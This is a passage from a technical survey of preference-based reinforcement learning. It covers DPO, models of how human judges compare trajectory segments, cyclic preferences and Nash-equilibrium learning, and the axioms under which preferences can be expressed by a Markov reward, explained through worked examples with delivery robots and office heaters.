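Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for language models in 2023. It uses a similar substitution, but instead of a bonus for randomness it has a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a response y, the objective is

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

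where β sets the strength of the penalty. Maximising it gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between rewards that the Bradley-Terry model uses. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on how much the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each response relative to the reference. Suppose β = 1 and training has raised y₁'s probability from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowered y₂'s from 0.04 to 0.03. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers y₁ is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.75), or two thirds.

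The term β log Z(x) is the best value the agent can achieve from the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. Subtracting this value from the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref), which is therefore an advantage. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same identity to add a reference policy to Contrastive Preference Learning. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state.

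When each segment is a single response to a prompt, the reward and the advantage differ only by a constant for each prompt, so both models of judgement predict the same choices. The success of DPO on single responses is therefore not evidence for one model over the other. The models can predict different choices for longer segments, where the value of the final state matters and may differ between the two segments being compared.

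### Judges with mistaken beliefs

A judge who goes by regret has to know what the best behaviour is, which depends on how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that this is often unrealistic, since people build AI systems partly to make decisions they can't make well themselves. They propose that people score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which adds an estimate of what comes next to the rewards so far:

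U(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end).

Here V is the judge's own forecast, which may be wrong. This model predicts the same choices as regret if the forecast is correct, nothing is random, and both segments start in the same place. The van's two clips score −6 + 50 = 44 and −3 + 41 = 38, which again differ by 6. But regret also depends on the starting point. Suppose one clip shows a van making the final move to its destination and another shows a van making the first correct move from the junction. Both have zero regret, so the regret model predicts indifference. Their bootstrapped returns are 50 and −2 + 46 = 44, so the bootstrapped return model strongly favours the first clip.

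Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it moves one step to the left edge of a grid, and in the other, two steps towards the treasure on the right. A judge who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first clip. If the learner's model of the grid includes walls, and the learner assumes that the judge knows about them, it would infer under the regret model that the judge likes the left edge. Under the bootstrapped model, it can attribute the choice to a high forecast V at the edge and leave the reward r unchanged.

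Comparisons can separate r from V. When two segments end in the same state, the forecasts cancel, so only the rewards affect the choice. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together reproduce all the judge's preferences between segments, then r correctly ranks whole futures by the judge's goals, even if the beliefs behind V are false. The theorem assumes that some reward function expresses those goals, and that the judge imagines a future whose long-run course doesn't depend on where it starts.

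Two simulated judges wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them believed the robot could pass through the walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger forecasts slowed learning, and using only pairs that ended in the same state sped it up. The model wasn't tested on people.

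Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens if the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the judge's goals, given unlimited comparisons and a learner that knows the true dynamics.

| The judge goes by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
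| Regret | only if the judge's beliefs are correct | only if the judge's beliefs are correct | only if the judge's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

The bootstrapped model does well in the first row because it reduces to partial return when V is 0 everywhere. A learner that assumes regret can fail there because it treats a small immediate gain as evidence that the action is best in the long run. No learner in the table can correct for a judge who uses regret and has false beliefs, because those beliefs affect the score of every step, not just the forecast at the end.

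### Work since 2025

One response to this disagreement is to get people to judge clips more like the algorithm assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this without changing what people want. Showing people each clip's regret or partial return brought their choices close to the target preference model, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to apply a model also worked, but when a follow-up asked them to use that training on a new task, it failed for one of the target models, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings, so developers can't rely on it.

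Another response is to compare full trajectories instead of clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the finding that partial return is a poor model of how people compare segments, and simulates comparisons of full trajectories. This makes credit assignment harder, because each judgement covers many more steps. Shorter clips reduce this problem but don't remove it. It affects advantages as well as rewards because, as Taranovic and colleagues stress in *PAWS*, comparisons constrain only the sum over a segment.

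Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge may not know the optimal policy and so can't estimate regret. They assume instead that the judge predicts how the policy being shown will continue, which the judge could learn by watching it. Under this model, the judge gives a van little credit for coming close to its destination if it usually drives past.

The forecast can be wrong by up to some amount ν, which affects the best length for a clip. With segments of L steps, N steps of viewing in total and rewards between 0 and 1, Assmus and colleagues show that the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

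(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν.

Longer clips shrink the bound's second term because the forecast concerns a more distant future, but they increase the first because the judge can view fewer of them. With γ = 0.99, a forecast error of 10 contributes 9.6 to the bound for clips of 5 steps and 6.1 for clips of 50. In a simulated running task, the best clip length rose with the amount of viewing, as the bound suggests. The judge was a program that based its forecasts on the true rewards from the rest of each run, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can forecast.

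## The view that policies can be chosen without any utility

Contrastive Preference Learning and DPO don't train a separate reward model, but both assume that every segment or response has a score and that differences in score explain the judge's choices. Other researchers drop this assumption. A score can rank trajectories as the judge does only if she can compare any two of them and her preferences never form a cycle, and either condition can fail.

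*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the first failure with cancer treatment. Earlier researchers had trained a simulated treatment policy with numerical rewards, including −60 for the death of a patient. The paper calls that number arbitrary and compares courses of treatment directly. Survival is better than death. If the patient survives both courses, one is better only if its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are both at least as low as the other's. Otherwise the two are incomparable. APRIL's judge, by contrast, added tumour size to toxicity, which fixes how much of one offsets a given amount of the other.

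Two options can be incomparable without being equally good. Suppose treatment X leaves a smaller tumour than Y but is more toxic, and Z is a slightly less toxic version of Y. X is incomparable to both Y and Z. If incomparable treatments had equal scores, Y and Z would both have the same score as X, but Z is better than Y.

A policy can lead to different results with different probabilities, so Fürnkranz and colleagues compare policies by stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every possible trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one. Suppose a treatment aims for a small tumour and low toxicity. One policy achieves neither with probability 0.1, only a small tumour with probability 0.2, only low toxicity with probability 0.2, and both with probability 0.5. For a second policy, these probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy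 has a 0.7 chance of a small tumour against 0.5 for the second, a 0.7 chance of low toxicity against 0.2, and a 0.5 chance of both against 0.1. It therefore dominates, and it would also have the higher expected score under any scores that respect the ordering. But in many pairs neither policy dominates, so there may be several optimal policies and no way to choose among them.

### Voting on actions

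The algorithm that Fürnkranz and colleagues propose, preference-based approximate policy iteration, starts with a random policy and improves it by comparing actions:

1. It picks a sample of states. In each one, it simulates every available action several times, following the current policy afterwards. These simulated runs are called rollouts.
2. It compares rollouts that begin with different actions. If those beginning with one action win significantly more often, it records a preference for that action in that state.
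3. For each pair of actions, it trains a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better.
4. In each state, the new policy takes the action with the most votes from the classifiers. The algorithm then returns to the first step.

Votes can be fractions. Suppose the classifiers give the medium dose a weight of 0.8 against the low dose and 0.6 against the high dose, and give the high dose 0.7 against the low dose. The medium dose then gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 votes, the high dose 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and the low dose 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the policy chooses the medium dose. These totals are numbers, but they only rank the actions within one state, and adding them along a trajectory wouldn't produce a meaningful score. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in a survey also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless class the method as value-based.

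An older version of policy iteration learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. In a pendulum-balancing task with nine actions, 27% of the sampled states met this condition, while 78% yielded at least one pairwise preference. The older method succeeded less often as the number of actions rose, but the pairwise method's success rate stayed about the same. Fürnkranz and colleagues derived these preferences from numerical rewards so they could compare the two methods.

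The cancer simulation used only the partial ordering. The algorithm trained on 1,000 simulated patients, who could receive one of four doses each month. On 200 new patients, its policy led to a lower death rate than any constant dose or random dosing, and no random choice among the constant doses could beat it on both toxicity and tumour size.

A program made all the comparisons. Four doses form six pairs, and the algorithm compared ten pairs of rollouts for each pair of doses, or 60 per state. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that each preference updates only one pair of actions in one state. Fürnkranz and colleagues say the missing link is a preference-based equivalent of the Bellman equation, which would carry information from preferences in one state to other states.

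### Ranking whole policies

Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013) compare policies instead of actions. Their algorithm runs two policies N times each, asks which trajectory is better in each pair, and estimates the probability that the first policy beats the second:

Pr(π₁ ≻ π₂) ≈ (number of pairs in which π₁'s trajectory wins) / N.

The algorithm compares candidate policies in pairs and ranks them by how many of the others they beat, counting an incomparable pair as half a win for each policy. An evolutionary search then creates new candidates by varying the parameters of the best ones.

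To save comparisons, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each win rate and stops comparing a pair once the interval excludes one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, determines the interval's width. If one policy is winning 60% of the time, a 95% interval excludes one half after about 185 comparisons, but if it is winning 75% of the time, 30 are enough.

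A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner was. Suppose a parcel robot's usual behaviour scores 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A new policy scores 1 on four trips out of five, but on the fifth it drops the parcel down the stairs and scores −10. The new policy wins 73% of comparisons on good trips and almost none on bad ones, so it wins 58% overall. Its expected score is −1.2, so an agent that maximised expected utility would reject it. Someone who doubts that the −10 measures anything may trust the win rate more, but choosing by win rate here would select a policy that destroys a fifth of the parcels.

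### A posterior over policies

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assume that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. For each possible target θ, their algorithm calculates the expected distance d(τ, θ) between a clip τ and the clips that θ would produce from the same starting state. The distance adds up the differences between the states and actions at each step. The probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

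Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often she makes mistakes. The algorithm updates a prior over policies with her answers, samples from the posterior and returns the most probable policy in the sample.

Suppose the parcel robot has only two possible targets, turning left and turning right, and that they are equally likely at first. Clips of the two turns lie a distance of 1 apart, and σ is 1. If the judge prefers the left turn, the probability that left is her target rises from 0.5 to Φ(1), or 0.84. A second preference for left raises it to 0.97.

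The algorithm can choose its questions by drawing two policies from the posterior and showing the judge a state in which they behave differently. A slower method picks the question whose answer should change the posterior most. In Mountain Car, an underpowered-car task also used to test APRIL, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The advantage was small in two of the other three tasks. The judge was a program that had access to a good policy and applied the same distance rule as the learner.

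Given a target, the negative distance to it gives every clip a score, so the method still uses a number, but that number doesn't measure how good the clip is. This can be a problem when the judge sees a clip that is better than anything her target would produce, or one that differs from it in harmless ways. Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks.

### Preferences that run in a circle

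Suppose three managers share the parcel robot, which can follow a fast, a quiet or a clean policy. From best to worst, the first manager ranks them fast, quiet, clean, the second quiet, clean, fast, and the third clean, fast, quiet. Each manager is consistent, but two of the three prefer fast to quiet, two prefer quiet to clean, and two prefer clean to fast. If the managers also answer at random 40% of the time, each of these majority preferences appears in 60% of comparisons.

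No score fits these results, because it would need U(fast) > U(quiet) > U(clean) > U(fast). In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate requires a difference of 0.41, so the score would have to fall by 0.41 three times and return to its starting value. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three policies the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

A cycle can also arise when every trajectory has a score and a single judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one policy produces trajectories that score 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. All three have the same expected score, so this cycle comes from comparing the policies by win rate.

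Game theory offers a way to choose in a cycle. Instead of looking for a policy that beats every rival, we can look for a mixed policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a policy solves

π* = argmax_π min_π′ Pr(π ≻ π′).

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call it a minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

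Suppose the robot chooses a policy at random before each delivery, with probabilities p_f, p_q and p_c for fast, quiet and clean. The three pure policies beat this mixture with these probabilities:

- fast: 0.5 + 0.1(p_q − p_c)
- quiet: 0.5 + 0.1(p_c − p_f)
- clean: 0.5 + 0.1(p_f − p_q)

None of the three win rates may exceed 0.5, so p_q ≤ p_c ≤ p_f ≤ p_q. The three probabilities must be equal, so each policy must be chosen a third of the time. A rival mixture can't exceed 0.5 either, because its win rate is an average of the three policies' win rates.

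No utility has this mixture as its only optimal policy, unless the agent also gets a bonus for randomness. The expected utility of a mixture is an average over its parts, so at least one part on its own does just as well. A utility that is equal for all three policies makes the mixture optimal, but it also makes always choosing fast optimal.

The mixture also changes smoothly when opinions shift. If fast beats quiet only 55% of the time, the equilibrium is 40% fast, 40% quiet and 20% clean. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks quiet highest, so an agent that maximises the score always chooses quiet, even though fast beats quiet. If fast beats quiet 65% of the time instead, the agent switches entirely to fast, even though clean beats fast 60% of the time. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar case to argue that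 the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than the best-scoring response does.

### Computing the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the equilibrium policy, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty guarantees that there is exactly one equilibrium.

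Their algorithm, Nash-MD, creates an opponent in each round by blending the current policy with the reference policy. It then makes responses that tend to beat this opponent more probable. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy, a measure of how much the two differ, is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, 8,000 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.1. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, and the researchers used an approximation for neural networks.

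On a summarisation task judged by another language model, Munos and colleagues' best variant beat a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback in 60% of comparisons. Changing the training opponent lowered the win rate to 49% for a variant that trained against its current self and to 15% for one that trained only against the original model. They caution that this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because one relied on a learned preference model and the other on a learned reward model.

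Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one player is enough, since both players in the game have the same options and opposite goals. Their algorithm samples a trajectory from the current policy and compares it with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The trajectory's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, divided equally among its steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. The reward for the same trajectory changes as the policy improves, because the trajectory is compared with better ones.

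In theory, the average of the policies from T rounds comes within 8H√(log A / T) of the equilibrium for tasks with H steps and A actions. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. The guarantee covers only the average, not the latest policy, which may keep moving around the cycle. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to end up at a point on a plane, and each direction lost to the one next to it. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles.

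Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play method with one that kept updating a Markov reward model. With three simulated groups of judges whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the reward-based agent typically settled on a single option. When the judge simply preferred the higher true reward, self-play learned at least as efficiently. It did noticeably worse on some tasks when the researchers flipped some of the judgements at random, perhaps because it had no reward model to average out the noise. Self-play was more reliable in a test where the agent had to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit in the last quarter of the run. That result doesn't count against trajectory utilities, because the method it beat used a Markov reward, which can't represent such a rule.

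*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that with another update rule the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium, without a penalty for leaving a reference policy. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The result requires an equilibrium that gives every option a nonzero probability. The managers' cycle has one, but adding a fourth policy that loses to the other three would violate the condition. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses treat the preference probabilities as known, and proposes a method that explores while learning, without training a preference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the equilibrium approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

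### The price of comparing everything

Wirth and colleagues object that policy ranking can't reuse its judgements, because each new pair of policies needs new ones. Ten candidate policies form 45 pairs. If the better policy in each pair wins 60% of the time, each pair needs 185 comparisons, for a total of more than 8,000 in one generation of the search. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for an entire Atari game. Policy iteration has a milder version of the problem, since its rollouts follow the current policy and go out of date when that policy changes. Wilson and colleagues avoid the problem because every answer continues to count in the posterior.

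The main reply is to train a preference model, which can then compare new responses without a human judge. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can keep this model and add to it from one round of training to the next. They expect a reward model to need relearning, because its scores depend on which responses people compared. In the managers' cycle, a score fitted only to the comparisons of fast with quiet and quiet with clean ranks fast first, while a score fitted only to quiet with clean and clean with fast ranks quiet first. A preference model can store 60% for each pair, regardless of which pairs come up most often. With limited data, though, it will also be less accurate for unfamiliar responses.

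The preference model is still a numerical function learned from judgements, but it scores pairs of responses instead of single ones, so it takes more computation to use. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of responses grows with the square of its size. Ranking eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while a reward model needs only eight scores.

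### How often are preferences cyclic?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one preference cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. However, a cycle doesn't always affect the choice of policy. If one response beats all the others, always giving that response is an equilibrium, whatever the preferences among the rest. A utility that ranks it first then leads to the right policy, even if it misorders many other pairs.

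There is less evidence about people. Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is a long-standing research question, according to Munos and colleagues. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined human scores in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. But this inconsistency may just be noise, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for, and it doesn't show how often people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

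*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) did count such cycles, but for language models judging long answers to questions. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures matter to developers who use such models as judges, but they don't measure the rate for people.

Some developers accept that cycles exist and fit a single score anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to judgements that form cycles and contradict a model trained on human-verified data. This makes sense if most cycles come from careless answers, but it removes real disagreement from the data if they come from people who want different things, as with the three managers.

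## When preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward

No score can represent preferences that form a cycle. Even preferences without a cycle may be impossible to represent with a step utility, as the example of the office manager and her carpet showed. Researchers have worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Which ones qualify depends on whether the reward must reproduce all of the judge's preferences or only lead to a policy that she considers best.

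### Four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries. It applies to reinforcement learning because a policy is a lottery over histories, meaning finite sequences of states (or observations) and actions. The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the judge prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
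- Independence: she likes A at least as much as B if and only if she likes a chance p of A, with C otherwise, at least as much as a chance p of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains the independence axiom with two coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second gives a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, because the two differ only when they land heads.

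The judge's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. This function is a utility in the strict sense of decision theory, like the one for the three holidays, so only its zero and unit are arbitrary. For the office manager, we can use her scores for crossing the hall as u, which are 2 for the carpet with dry wheels, −2 for the carpet with wet wheels, and 1 for the tiles.

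The four axioms already guarantee a reward of a kind. Let h·t be the history h followed by one more step t, and define the reward for that step as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history. But each reward depends on the history h. If the manager assigns utility 0 to the history when the robot reaches the hall, whichever way it came, then crossing the carpet earns 2 after the corridor and −2 after the kitchen. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past.

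### A fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, a fair coin decides between two histories, say a perfect delivery on heads and a spoiled one on tails. We can put a one-minute wait before the perfect delivery or before the spoiled one. Either way, the robot has an even chance of having to wait, and the axiom requires the judge not to care which delivery we delay.

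The general version allows for discounting by weighting the coin. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the judge is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B alone otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A alone otherwise.

Writing out the expected utilities and rearranging gives

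u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the gap between them or leave it alone, but can't widen or reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). For any history h that follows t, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

We can apply this again to the first step of h, then to the second, and so on, until u is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on a single step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if such a Markov reward and discount exist. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Because the discount may vary from step to step, the theorem covers several standard objectives. Setting γ(t) = 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and γ(t) = 0 at a step ends the task, since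 nothing after that step counts.

The office manager's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Let t be the trip through the kitchen, A crossing the carpet, and B going round on the tiles. Without t, A is better than B by 2 − 1 = 1. After t, A is worse than B by 3, so γ(t) would have to be −3.

Her preferences may still satisfy the axiom if we describe histories by what she sees, including the wheels. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, where a designer sets the goal and may observe more than the agent does. The manager could then watch the robot and send it a Markov reward computed from her own observations, but this is little help to an algorithm that has to predict the reward from the robot's state.

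### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already studied the problem for decision processes in which the agent observes the state. They add one of three axioms, each stronger than the last, to the original four.

The weakest is memorylessness, which requires the judge to rank the possible futures from a state in the same way whatever happened before. This leads to the formula

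u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. Suppose the robot can load a second parcel at the dock, which doubles the value of everything it does afterwards, good or bad, and its state doesn't record the load. A trip worth 5 is now worth 10 and a trip worth −1 is worth −2. The robot should make the same choices with one parcel as with two, so it needs no memory, but the multiplier is 2 and no ordinary discount can take its place. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memorylessness always allows an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the long-run value of every policy exists.

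Their second axiom, additivity, fixes every multiplier at 1, which gives the plain sum of rewards that most algorithms assume. If part of a trajectory is already settled, the agent can therefore ignore it and optimise the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) may also exceed 1.

Under the strongest axiom, a trajectory's utility depends only on its first and last states, as in chess but not in figure skating. The utility is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. Undiscounted potential shaping adds a total of the same form to a return.

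### Exactly one of two

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small task that no Markov reward can express. An agent passes through two states and has the same two actions in each. A trajectory is good if the agent takes a different action in each state, and bad otherwise.

For example, suppose a robot passes through a front office and then a back office every night, and in each it can turn the heater on or leave it off. The manager wants exactly one heater running, because two would overload the circuit and with none the pipes would freeze. Let b(on) and b(off) be the rewards for the two actions in the back office, and f(on) and f(off) those in the front office. The manager prefers on-off to on-on, so

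f(on) + γ b(off) > f(on) + γ b(on), and therefore b(off) > b(on).

She also prefers off-on to off-off, so

f(off) + γ b(on) > f(off) + γ b(off), and therefore b(on) > b(off).

These conclusions contradict each other. Changing the discount doesn't remove the contradiction, even if the discount depends on what the robot did in the front office, because each comparison involves only one front-office action. Abel and colleagues prove that changing how the environment moves between states doesn't remove it either. In terms of the fifth axiom, turning on the front heater reverses the ranking of what to do in the back office.

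The contradiction disappears if the state also records the robot's first action. This splits the back office into two states, "back office with the front heater on" and "back office with the front heater off". The reward can then be 1 for choosing "off" in the first state or "on" in the second, and 0 for everything else. Both good trajectories get the same positive return, and both bad ones get 0.

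### Testing a task

Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For each type, they prove that some combination of task and environment has no suitable Markov reward. The exactly-one task is the counterexample for all three.

Whether a suitable Markov reward exists can depend on whether acceptable combinations must have equal returns or only higher returns than unacceptable ones. Suppose the manager only minds frozen pipes, so every combination except off-off is acceptable. A reward of 1 for each heater turned on gives returns of 2 for on-on, 1 for on-off and off-on, and 0 for off-off, which puts every acceptable combination above off-off. But no Markov reward gives the three acceptable combinations equal returns and off-off a lower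 one. If on-on and on-off have equal returns, the two actions in the back office must have the same reward. If on-on and off-on also have equal returns, so must the two actions in the front office, and then all four returns are equal.

For a finite environment, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable Markov reward exists, and find one if it does. When the task is a ranking of trajectories, each return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every preference becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm requires each preferred trajectory's return to be higher by at least ε and uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is 0, no Markov reward expresses the task. For the heaters, two of the inequalities are b(off) − b(on) ≥ ε and b(on) − b(off) ≥ ε (leaving out the discount). Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε can't be positive and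 the algorithm reports failure.

For policies, the algorithm computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is also a weighted sum of the rewards, with these discounted counts as the weights. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the acceptable policies have higher values than all of these, they have higher values than every other policy as well.

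Polynomial time here means polynomial in the length of the task's description, which can be very long. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies to rank. The result also assumes that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard for rankings of policies if rewards must come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1.

They also ran the test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets whose policies were less alike were less likely to have one. The results show that failures aren't confined to specially built examples, but not how often real tasks lack a suitable reward, because random sets of policies may not resemble what people want.

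The method extends to several environments with the same states and actions. It finds a single reward that works in all of them if one exists, but one may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

### Matching only the best policy

The survey requires only that the learned utility lead to a policy that is optimal for the judge, which is a much easier standard to meet. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other.

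For the heaters, suppose we choose "front on, back off". The undiscounted returns are then 2 for on-off, 0 for on-on and off-off, and −2 for off-on. The robot turns on only the front heater, which is one of the manager's two favourite results, although her other favourite has the lowest return. Every optimal policy under this reward is optimal for her, so the reward meets the survey's standard. It isn't optimality-equivalent to her utility, and no Markov reward can be, because any that made both of her favourites optimal would make the two bad combinations optimal too.

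(The rewards of 1 and −1 work here because every run lasts two moves. If the robot could prolong the task, it might take a wrong turn, lose 1, and then collect 1 for each step of a long way back. Giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it removes this temptation.)

However, we had to know a good policy in advance to write this reward, and a learner that fits a step utility to the manager's judgements won't necessarily find the same reward. Suppose she compares each good combination with each bad one equally often. When the two combinations share a front-office action, half of the comparisons favour "off" in the back office and half favour "on". The same split occurs in the front office when they share a back-office action. However much of this data the learner has, the best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives both actions in each office the same reward, which makes every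 policy optimal.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) care about the whole ranking, as Skalse and colleagues do, because training often fails to reach an optimal policy. The heater example shows how a reward that gets only the optimum right can mislead. If the front heater breaks and must stay off, the robot has to choose between off-off, with a return of 0, and off-on, with a return of −2. It chooses off-off, and the pipes freeze.

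### When the best policy needs memory

Even the weaker standard cannot always be met. In a finite decision process with discounting, a Markov reward can meet it exactly when at least one of the judge's best policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Every Markov reward in such a process has an optimal policy of this kind, so if the judge considers no such policy best, every Markov reward has an optimal policy that she would reject. If she does consider one best, we can reward the agent for following it.

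Suppose the staff now control the front heater and leave it on half the time. The robot sees it on the way past, but once it reaches the back office, its state records only where it is. A robot that remembers the front heater can set the back heater the opposite way and satisfy the manager every night. One that doesn't remember satisfies her on half the nights, whether it always turns the back heater on, never does, or tosses a coin. Any Markov reward makes at least one of these inferior policies optimal. As before, adding the front heater to the state solves the problem.

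Bowling and colleagues give an example that involves risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. The goal is a high average total with little variation, measured by, say, the mean minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, but the agent has to remember the first number.

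They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and note that a larger state can repair it. If the state includes the first number, a Markov reward can make the best policy optimal. It still can't express the full goal, because a variance penalty also violates independence. A certain 2 scores higher than a certain 1. But an even chance of 2 or 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − 4 × 1 = −3, while an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Mixing both options with 0 reverses the preference, and adding memory to the state doesn't prevent this.

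### Optimal policies without any reward

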